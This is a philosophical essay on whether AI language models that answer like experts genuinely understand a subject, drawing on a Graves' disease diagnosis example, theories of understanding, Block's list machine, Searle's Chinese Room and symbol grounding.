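# Does an AI model that reasons like a specialist understand the subject?

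## What does it mean to understand a subject?

Understanding a subject, as most people use the phrase, takes more than having the right answers about it, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes. The disagreement has become practical now that artificial intelligence (AI) models answer expert questions about as well as experts do. Suppose two doctors see a patient with weight loss, trembling hands, a racing pulse and bulging eyes, and both correctly diagnose Graves' disease. One has simply memorised a case with these symptoms and this answer. The other can also say what would change if the eyes were normal. The weight loss, tremor and racing pulse all come from an overactive thyroid gland, so the thyroid would still be the place to look. But the bulging comes from the immune disorder that makes the gland overactive in Graves' disease. Without bulging eyes, other causes become more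 likely, such as a lump that makes hormone on its own, or an inflamed gland leaking hormone it made earlier. A leaking gland needs different treatment. But both doctors give the same answer for the actual patient, so nobody could tell from that answer which of them had only memorised it.

The AI systems in the debate are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust by training it on examples. Its basic training task is to predict the next piece of text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. Pretraining, often on trillions of words, produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining, on sample conversations and human rankings of answers, turns that system into an assistant. Reasoning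 models are language models trained further to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Many of the strongest models also handle images and audio, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models*, so the name "language model" is now a little narrow.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers. Leading models have matched or beaten people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and professional exams. But both doctors would pass a benchmark that included their patient's case. Millière and Buckner borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance (how a system does on a test) and competence (the capacity the test is meant to measure). Performance is imperfect evidence of competence, because a system can succeed by picking up a superficial cue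 or fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity.

### Knowing facts and understanding a subject

A person can know a fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining but knows very little about why it is raining, what rain consists of or when it will stop. The things people try to understand, such as quantum mechanics or the US Civil War, have connected parts. Even a spilled cup of coffee makes sense only in connection with the knee that jostled the table. The contrast between knowledge and understanding is old. Several scholars of ancient philosophy argue that the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because Aristotle held that a person has it only when they grasp a thing's cause.

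Learning some causes may not be enough for the memorising doctor to understand why a symptom occurs. According to Lawler's *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, a person can know why a house burned down just by knowing that faulty wiring caused the fire, but to understand why, they also need the facts or principles that connect the wiring with the fire. Similarly, a doctor can know that the eyes bulge because of Graves' disease with no idea how the two are connected.

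Lawler also argues, however, that people can acquire at least some of these connecting stories from someone else's testimony, which makes it hard to claim that having such a story is enough for understanding. The memorising doctor could learn the story about the immune disorder by heart, recite it perfectly, and be no better equipped to help the next patient. Philosophers widely agree that memorising an accurate explanation is not enough to understand it, but they agree much less about what is missing.

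### What the memorising doctor lacks

One answer is that understanding a subject means grasping connections. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, reports a view common among philosophers of science that scientists want more than a range of true beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that to understand is to "grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Kvanvig's connections are relations of coherence, which presumably hold among the contents of a person's beliefs. For Grimm, a person grasps dependence relations in the world, of which causation is one kind. The two accounts differ when a set of beliefs is coherent but wrong. The ancient theory of the four humours linked symptoms, causes and treatments quite neatly, but a physician who mastered it grasped few of the dependencies in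 actual bodies.

"Grasp" is a metaphor, and neither version quite says what a person does when grasping. The philosopher Alison Hills gives it content by listing abilities. Let *p* be the fact to explain and *q* the reason for it. Someone who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances:

- follow an explanation of why *p* that someone else gives;
- explain why *p* in her own words;
- draw the conclusion that *p*, or that probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
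- draw the conclusion that *p′* from the information that *q′*, where *p′* and *q′* are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same;
- given *p*, supply the right explanation, *q*;
- given *p′*, supply the right explanation, *q′*.

Someone with a good memory can fake a fair amount of this. The memorising doctor can produce *q* on hearing *p* and *p* on hearing *q*, and with a little paraphrasing might pass for someone explaining in his own words. He fails on *p′* and *q′*, the patient whose eyes are normal. Sullivan notes in *Understanding* that there is considerable agreement that understanding why consists partly in abilities like constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Many philosophers have inferred that understanding is a kind of know-how, like a practical skill. Sullivan denies this and holds that these are the same cognitive abilities that ordinary knowledge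 of facts involves. The two sides disagree about how to classify the abilities, but both expect a person who understands to have them.

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that understanding depends on a scientist's skill in using a theory to construct explanations. One sign of this skill is seeing roughly what follows from the theory without working through the calculation. A doctor who has this skill with thyroid physiology can say straight away that the patient's level of the pituitary hormone that normally stimulates the thyroid will be low. De Regt also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theories show why it is not sufficient, since they can give believers a strong feeling that everything makes sense.

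A different account, held by Daniel Wilkenfeld, treats understanding as compression. On his view, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a compact representation from which she can generate useful information about it. The memorising doctor needs a new entry for every case, while the other doctor can remember one mechanism and work out the cases from it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin likewise says that "comprehension is compression", and many computer scientists think something similar.

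Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, set the idea out in terms of description length. A model *M* compresses some data *D* if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

Here *L* is length in bits, and *L(D | M)* is the length of what still has to be recorded once one has the model. Reporting each hour's weather as rain or dry takes 24 symbols a day. An observer who has noticed that a cold front brings a six-hour band of rain can report just the hour the band starts and any exceptions. The report is shorter because it can leave out whatever the pattern already predicts.

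Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding from compression. Their main example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws help predict where Venus will be next month, because they exploit regularities in the planets' motion rather than in the notation. A smaller model is also not always better. Logicians can define every connective of propositional logic from a single one, written ↑ and meaning "not both", which shrinks the vocabulary. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and the extra work of applying the model outweighs the benefit of a smaller vocabulary.

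Their own definition therefore depends on where the compression comes from. A system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and that helps it predict and compress data in that domain. For language models, the question then becomes whether they have picked up the structure of the world the text describes or only that of relations among words, rather than whether they "merely" compress text. Queloz and Beckmann add that structure in text can itself be shallow or deep. A system that has captured English grammar has found much deeper structure than one that has captured only which words tend to follow which.

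### Freeborn's definition

Most of these accounts were developed to describe human understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes one that should also fit machines and deliberately leaves out consciousness and language. On his definition, how far a system *S* has systematic understanding of *p*, a property of some target *T*, depends on how far it meets four conditions.

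The first is that *S* contains a part, *M*, that is an adequate model of some aspect of *T*, meaning that it is fit for its purpose. The model may simplify or even distort, as long as it predicts *p* accurately enough and does so because it represents something about the target. For example, a doctor's picture of an overactive thyroid as a gland that something is overstimulating leaves out nearly all of the biochemistry, but it can still be adequate.

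Second, *M* has to track *p* systematically, without memorising it. Freeborn treats memorisation as the limiting case in which a system gets no real compression, so that its description grows with the number of examples, like a look-up table. One test is to vary features of the situation that should make no difference to *p* and see whether the prediction holds steady:

$$\hat{p}(S, \omega) \approx \hat{p}(S, \pi(\omega))$$

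where *ω* is a situation and *π* is a change that leaves the relevant structure alone. If the patient lists the same symptoms in another order and in everyday words, the diagnosis should stay put. Freeborn presents this as a necessary condition only, which is right, because a doctor who said "Graves' disease" to everyone would pass it. The requirement that *M* track *p* has to do the rest. When the bulging eyes go, the prediction should move.

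The third condition requires bridge principles, which are stable mappings between the model's terms and the target's. For the doctor, these include whatever ties "too much hormone" in the mental picture to a number on this patient's blood test. For a neural network, they include the steps that turn the world into input data and the rules that turn output scores into a claim about the world. Freeborn requires that these mappings be in place before anyone sees the results, run automatically, and be part of how the system itself works. Otherwise, a helpful interpreter could supply the understanding from outside. So if anything understands, it is often the whole deployed system rather than the trained network alone.

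Finally, *S* must be able to use *M* to derive, at least approximately, certain properties of *p*. A network that contains facts about thyroid disease but never uses them to produce its answers would fail this condition, even if a researcher with special instruments could read those facts from inside the network.

Freeborn calls this conception deliberately thin. For one thing, it does not require a grasp of causes, which matters in medicine. A causal version would require the model to represent what happens when somebody intervenes, which statisticians write as *P(p | do(X = x))*, and not just what tends to accompany what, *P(p | X = x)*. Freeborn sketches that version without developing it. The doctor who understands Graves' disease has some of this causal knowledge. She can say that lowering the hormone will slow the pulse but will not by itself correct the eye problems. Freeborn is also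 cautious about language models in particular. He separates the question of whether a model understands human language from the question of whether understanding the language gives it any understanding of the world, which people tend to confuse. His examples are mostly simpler networks with well-defined targets. He thinks these often do meet the four conditions in restricted respects, though in what he calls a fractured form.

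### Functional and genuine understanding

On some of these accounts, a machine would need only the right abilities to understand a subject. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives the purest version, treating a domain as a set of questions and understanding it as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. Any interesting domain has far too many questions to ask them all, so the paper uses statistical bounds on how many an examiner would have to sample. It also gives explanations a special place, because an answer with an explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked. The philosopher Robert Brandom likewise identifies understanding with practical mastery, and Hills's list belongs here too if read simply as a list of abilities. On any of these views, the memorising doctor fails because there are questions he would get wrong, and a machine that got them right would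 understand, whatever was going on inside it.

Wilkenfeld, Freeborn, and Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a subject requires an internal model, a structure inside the system that mirrors how the parts of the subject depend on one another and that the system uses to make predictions. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), uses a similar criterion, a stable but flexible world model that lets a system generalise and reason in unfamiliar conditions. On these accounts, good answers are evidence of understanding but do not constitute it. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with two agents who have identical track records but organise their knowledge differently, so that only one of them will cope with a novel case. They also point out that some people cope without relying on a model, as Achilles did when he fought reliably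 well mainly because of his reflexes and strength.

Kvanvig and de Regt are harder to place. Kvanvig says that grasping or seeing connections is a subjective element in understanding. An internal model might be enough if this means organising and using information in a certain way, but if it means consciously seeing the connections, it is not obvious that any amount of organisation would be enough. De Regt's skill with a theory looks like an ability that a machine could perhaps be tested for. However, Freeborn classes de Regt's theory as explicitly psychological, and does not try to capture all of it because deep learning systems seem to lack the psychology.

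Other accounts require something more. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "kind of embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". When a person says that it is raining, listeners assume that the speaker has felt rain. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, which deals with understanding whole subject matters, an agent understands a subject only if she sufficiently commits herself to a theory of it, and it is unclear what would count as a machine doing that. Others hold that understanding must involve conscious experience. De Regt's argument about the feeling of understanding counts against requiring a felt "aha!", but it leaves open whether some other kind of experience is necessary.

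Two terms distinguish these claims. *Functional understanding* is defined by what a system can do with a subject: explain it, predict with it, apply it, and handle new and "what if" cases. *Genuine understanding* is understanding in the fuller sense that critics say behaviour cannot guarantee. Accounts differ on whether the additional requirement is inner organisation, contact with the world, or consciousness. (De Regt uses the phrase more narrowly, to distinguish understanding from the mere feeling of it.) The label "genuine" is not meant to imply that functional understanding falls short. Someone who agrees with Brandom will say that functional understanding is all the understanding there is, and that the critics' additional requirement adds nothing.

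Understanding in either sense comes in degrees. In Freeborn's example of the planets, Brahe could list where Mars had been and interpolate to where it would be shortly, which Freeborn counts as very limited understanding. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton could derive the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Gauss could derive the inverse square from the way a field spreads out evenly from a point in three-dimensional space. *Explicating objectual understanding* gives three scales on which understanding can vary: how well the agent can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the agent's commitment to it is. The better of the two doctors may still not know why the immune disorder reaches the tissue behind the eyes, which a specialist would know. So it is probably better to ask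 how much of which parts of medicine the model understands, and in which sense, than to ask whether it understands medicine.

### Three camps

Much of the public argument has gone on without these distinctions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, September 2026) sorts the participants into three camps. One camp, the "anthropomorphisers", freely applies words like "understanding" to language models. Queloz and Beckmann include in it the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as well as Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who in 2023 saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

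"Deflationists" think that words like "understand" are out of place, and that we should speak instead of matrix multiplication, word statistics and pattern-matching. They include the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Gary Marcus, and Emily Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots". Some deflationists argue that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, predicting text is all the model does, and so it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It overlooks posttraining, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not show that models understand anything, and the question stays open until somebody examines the trained models.

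Anthropomorphisers and deflationists also disagree less than they seem to when they mean different things by "understanding". One can consistently say that a model has functional understanding of thyroid disease but lacks genuine understanding of it.

The third camp, the "indifferentists", think the question is pointless because, if the outputs are what we want, it does not matter how the model arrived at them. Queloz and Beckmann remark that people act on this view more often than they defend it in print. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos comes close to it in the Harvard Gazette, where he looks forward to specialised models that might find cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is, and says that this would be useful whether or not it counted as understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reject all three positions. They object to indifferentism because a doctor who has a model's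 diagnosis of a puzzling case must decide whether to trust it.

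## Can expert behaviour alone prove understanding?

One question about a patient with normal eyes can expose the doctor who memorised a single case of Graves' disease. A doctor who had memorised a thousand cases would take longer to expose. It is harder to say whether good answers to every possible question would prove understanding. Philosophers have argued about this since 1950, mostly by imagining machines that nobody could build at the time.

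### Turing's test and practical mastery

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. He thought that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would come down to something like an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now known as the Turing test, a judge has to tell the machine from the human.

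Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a computer after five minutes of questioning. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Similarly, in medicine, blinded doctors could not tell a model's diagnoses from those of colleagues.

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the question of whether a machine could pass his test. He did not define thinking as passing it. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail, so at most he treated passing as sufficient for thinking. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) defends Turing along these lines, allowing that language models may not be intelligent but holding that this matters less than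 whether people take them to be.

Rapaport also notes that Turing compares the game, without the human competitor, to an oral examination. Examiners use these to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", which is what one would want to know about the two doctors. How much an oral examination reveals depends on the examiner. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Somebody chatting to a model about their thyroid is having a friendly conversation, and may be satisfied with answers that an endocrinologist looking for weaknesses would find fault with.

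Some philosophers go further than Turing and hold that understanding is simply the mastery a good examiner looks for. Robert Brandom's account tends toward this view. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents" rather than causes. Michael Dummett held that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of what the words mean as we do a human, however different its mechanism. Many readers find a similar view in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, lists him beside Ryle as a classic source of behaviourism, though it is disputed whether Wittgenstein was a behaviourist.

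This view fits how people learn and use the word "understand". A teacher decides that a pupil understands fractions by seeing what the pupil can do with them, without looking inside the pupil's head. If understanding consists only of such abilities, someone who accepts that a system would answer every question well but still asks whether it "really" understands is confused about the word.

### Block's machine

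The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981. Before attacking the behaviourist view, Block repairs it. Passing an actual test cannot be what intelligence is, because human judges are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore takes the judge out of the definition. He also speaks of a capacity rather than a disposition, since an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might have reasons to play dumb. On the repaired view, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever.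 (By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.)

The repaired view survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A good enough actor can show every sign of pain without being in pain, but it is much harder to see how anything without intelligence could fake it perfectly for every possible question, as Block's machine is supposed to do.

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is finite. Block imagines a very large team listing all of those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout, and a machine that stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says this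 machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour.

This machine is the memorising doctor with an unlimited memory. When asked what would change if the patient's eyes were normal, it gives an excellent answer because somebody on the team thought of the question and wrote the answer down. The team's prewritten answers also cover every other item on Alison Hills's list of abilities, including the ones about similar but different cases.

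Block responds to the objection that every computer owes its intelligence to its programmers. He says programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and what it then worked out would be its own. Any good pun the list machine makes, however, was first made by someone on the team. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess. Block thinks the list machine is unintelligent because all it does is search a list, not because its answers are borrowed, so it would be just as stupid if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

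Block also accepts that a mind could work differently from a human one. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology is organised quite differently from ours. He says that refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour does not count as intelligence.

Pelczar argues that a system's internal wiring makes no difference to whether it thinks or is conscious. He describes a version of Block's machine in which a vast set of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain, matching each pattern of signals from the senses to a stored pattern of signals to the muscles. On his view, a system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain believes whatever you believe, even if it works by looking up its responses. He thinks it would also be conscious, though because of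 the laws of nature rather than because of what consciousness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that his machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this follows from the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not from its inner processes. Pelczar's position is consistent, but it implies that a long enough list can understand thyroid disease. Most people find that absurd, which is some evidence about what they mean by "understand" but weaker evidence about what minds are.

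### A machine that nobody could build

The list would be impossibly long. Take a conversation of only 100 words, and suppose that any of 10,000 words could go in each place. The number of possible strings is

$$(10^{4})^{100} = 10^{400}$$

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole string, storing all 10<sup>400</sup> strings would take 10<sup>320</sup> universes. Nearly all of the strings are gibberish, but keeping only one in every 10<sup>100</sup> would still leave 10<sup>300</sup>, far too many to store. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation is larger, at 10<sup>1500</sup>, based on 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation of 100 sentences. He also describes a smaller machine that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge speaks 50 of the 100 sentences, this machine needs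 about 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. If understanding is the capacity to answer well, then nothing could have that capacity without understanding, so even a possible machine that did would refute the definition, whether or not anyone could build it. He seems right, since a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if there were no paper clips.

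No actual machine could get through an hour of open questioning by looking up whole conversations, because the universe has no room to store them all. A system that does get through must therefore exploit regularities in the questions and answers. This is the kind of compression that Wilkenfeld, Queloz and Beckmann connect with understanding. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence could be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avoid such an explosion. Block answered that this definition gives him what he wanted, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system.

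Avoiding the explosion is also a fairly weak condition. Block suggests that a machine that only had to match an ordinary person might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks, because people misread questions and get bored. He also imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This computer would avoid the explosion, and Block thinks it is "arguably" unintelligent too, although he admits he has not fully made the case. This example is much less persuasive than the list, because the particle computer has to track everything that happens in your brain when you think, in very fine detail, and some of that processing might amount to thinking.

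Language models are not list machines. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text that is demonstrably absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A training text of ten trillion words contains at most about 10<sup>13</sup> different stretches of 100 words, a tiny fraction of 10<sup>400</sup>. Sceptics can adopt a more moderate hypothesis, which Millière and Buckner also describe, that the models fill in the gaps between memorised examples, and so do well on questions close to what they have seen and badly elsewhere. Such a system could certainly exist, unlike Block's machine.

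### The Chinese Room

Block's argument concerns one very simple kind of program, but the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tried to show that no program would be enough for understanding. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

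Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers who write them get so good at writing them, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer running the rules as a program would do, Searle concludes that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

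Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, later set the argument out in steps, which in slightly different words are:

1. A computer program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols without reference to what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

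The room is meant to support premise 3. Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He is attacking what he calls "strong AI", the view that anything running the right program *must* have a mind because running it is all there is to having one. He says explicitly that he has not tried to prove that computers cannot think. In his view, brains are machines that think, and whether something made of other materials could think too is an open question.

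Few of Searle's critics deny premise 2, though he lists one objection that mental contents are an illusion and brains contain only syntax. Most replies address premise 3 or try to get around it by adding something to the program.

**The systems reply** is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. If so, the room does not support premise 3. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics might respond that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to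 think the Chinese one understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

That last charge is fair, but it can also be made against Searle. His step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands" assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside them understands. He gives no argument for this assumption, and it is not obvious. A person with a second mind inside their own would be very strange, and intuitions about ordinary people may be a poor guide to such a case. The systems reply therefore shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the room lacks understanding, though it does not show that the room understands.

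Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a related worry in the same 1990 issue of Scientific American as Searle. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room and sees no glow might conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic. That would be a mistake, because the experiment shows only that slowly waved magnets give off nothing we can see. Symbol-shuffling at the pace of a man with a rule book may be similarly misleading. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have causal powers for physics to discover, while symbols considered as symbols have none beyond producing the next step of the program. He adds that the man could read the same symbols as chess moves, and a passer-by could read them as stock market predictions, so the symbols have no meaning of their own. This is more convincing for a handful of symbols than for a whole language, because anyone who read thousands of pages of medical Chinese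 as sensible chess games would have to supply most of the meaning themselves.

**The robot reply** adds to the program without challenging premise 3. The idea is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things they stand for. Searle notes that this concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies move the arms, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since it addresses what the man understands, while the claim was about the robot.

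According to **the brain simulator reply**, if a Chinese speaker understands Chinese, so should a program that copies the firing of every neuron in the speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the man's symbols with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to the rule book, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a computer simulation of a stomach does not digest pizza.

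Much depends on whether that comparison is a good one. Searle insists that understanding is like digestion, which a simulated stomach doesn't perform. His opponents think it is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform. The pipes example can't settle the disagreement, because each side will describe the pipes to fit its own view.

This reply also gives some reason to doubt premise 1. Programs may be purely formal, but a running computer is a physical object. Searle grants that his own computers give off heat and that logic does not rule out their giving off consciousness too, though he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. He argues that supporters of strong AI cannot appeal to this possibility, because they claim that only the program matters. Someone who merely thinks that a particular computer understands thyroid disease is not committed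 to that claim.

### The room after language models

Neither Schank's program nor Searle's rule book learned anything, and some recent writers think this matters. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because it assumes a particular picture of AI, in which someone writes the rules in advance and each symbol is an isolated token. The rule book relates "mountain" no more closely to "river" than to any other word. In a trained network, words have positions in a high-dimensional space that reflect relations among the things the words stand for, though no one wrote these relations down as rules. Kim concludes that an intuition about a man with a rule book needs separate support before anyone applies it to a system that works so differently, but does not claim to refute Searle or that current models understand.

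Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and says the classical argument no longer holds. It argues that language models place "shoe" close to "boot" and far from "tree", so Searle's assertion that computers have no semantics is no longer true. A critic might object that this only relates words to other words, but the essay replies that many models now take in images as well, and can recognise an apple when someone points a camera at one. The essay leaves open whether models have any experience of understanding.

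Searle answered some of this before language models existed. In 1990, supporters of neural networks were saying that his argument applied only to old-fashioned programs. In reply, he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one node in a network. None of them understands Chinese. One man can also compute step by step anything that a network computes in parallel. His rule book could contain a language model's numerical settings, with instructions to multiply and add them, and he would learn no Chinese from it. The images from the camera would reach him as more numbers.

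This seems correct as a point about the argument's logic. A language model is a program in Searle's sense, whether or not it was learned, so if premise 3 is true, it applies to the model. The newsletter's map of meanings does not refute that premise, because Searle would describe the map as more relations among symbols. Kim similarly concedes that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

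Kim has the stronger argument about the intuition behind premise 3, though. If producing each word took a trillion multiplications, a man doing one per second would need more than 30,000 years per word. Nobody can really imagine this. People instead imagine a man leafing through a book, which is much more like Block's list machine than like a language model. Their certainty that there is no understanding in the room may come from the simplicity of the procedure they picture. That simplicity would be a good reason to deny that a list understands, but the same reason would not apply to every program.

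### What behaviour can show

"Prove" could mean two things here. The claim could be that expert behaviour logically entails understanding, so that anything able to answer every question as an expert would must understand the subject. Or it could be that understanding is the best explanation of the expert behaviour an actual system has shown. A single conceivable exception defeats the first claim, and Block's machine is such an exception for anybody who agrees that it understands nothing. The machine does not defeat the second claim, because when a real model gives a good account of Graves' disease, nobody has to consider whether it might be searching a list larger than the universe.

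Probability makes the difference easier to see. Let *U* be the hypothesis that a system understands, and *B* the behaviour it has shown. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid B)}{P(\neg U \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid U)}{P(B \mid \neg U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}$$

If the behaviour entailed understanding, *P(B | ¬U)*, the probability of seeing it from a system that does not understand, would be zero. Block's machine shows that logic alone does not make it zero. It could be tiny or large, depending on how else the behaviour can be produced. If the examiner's questions come from a published exam that the model has read, a system without understanding could easily answer them, so good answers are weak evidence. They are better evidence if the examiner made up the patient that morning and then changed the symptoms during the exam.

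The same answers can be stronger evidence of understanding in a student than in a model. No student has read trillions of words, so an examiner can usually rule out memorisation with a few unexpected questions. With a language model, memorisation and shallow shortcuts remain serious possibilities for longer.

How much behaviour can show also depends on what "understanding" means. If it requires an internal model of the subject, then success on unfamiliar cases is evidence of understanding, because systems without such a model tend to fail on them. But if it requires consciousness, and an unconscious system could behave in exactly the same way, then the behaviour is equally likely with or without understanding, and questioning the system can't show whether it understands.

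Searle accepts much of this. One reply to the Chinese Room combines the other replies by imagining a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves just like a person. Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that such a robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would abandon that view if he learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did. So he treats behaviour as real evidence of a mind, but facts about how the system produces that behaviour can outweigh it.

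Block agrees that these further facts matter, but he and Searle disagree about which ones count. Block thinks some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent, but he denies that his list machine is, because its processing lacks a certain "richness", which he admits he cannot define. If richness is the right test, research on what happens inside a model when it answers could do much to settle whether it understands. Goldstein and Levinstein take this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They treat memorisation as a rival explanation and check it against what researchers have found inside the networks. No such finding would satisfy Searle. He would see a detailed internal model of the thyroid as one more arrangement of symbols, and would still ask what makes any of them about a thyroid gland.

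## Does genuine understanding need contact with the world, or consciousness?

Searle's question of what makes a symbol refer to a thyroid gland seems easy to answer in a doctor's case. She learned the word from people who showed her the gland, and she has felt it move under her fingers as patients swallowed. A language model trained only on text has had no such contact with a thyroid, and as far as anyone knows, it feels nothing when it writes about one. Critics have offered both the lack of contact and the lack of experience as the reason a model that talks like an expert lacks genuine understanding. These reasons are separate, since a robot could examine necks without experiencing anything, and a conscious person can learn about some parts of the world entirely from books.

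### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

Philosophers and AI researchers use the word *grounding* for the connection between words and the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the best-known problem about it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks English might eventually work out what the words mean, much as scholars have deciphered dead languages, because they know what sorts of things people write about. Harnad's harder case is a learner who has no first language, and who could look up words forever and find only other words.

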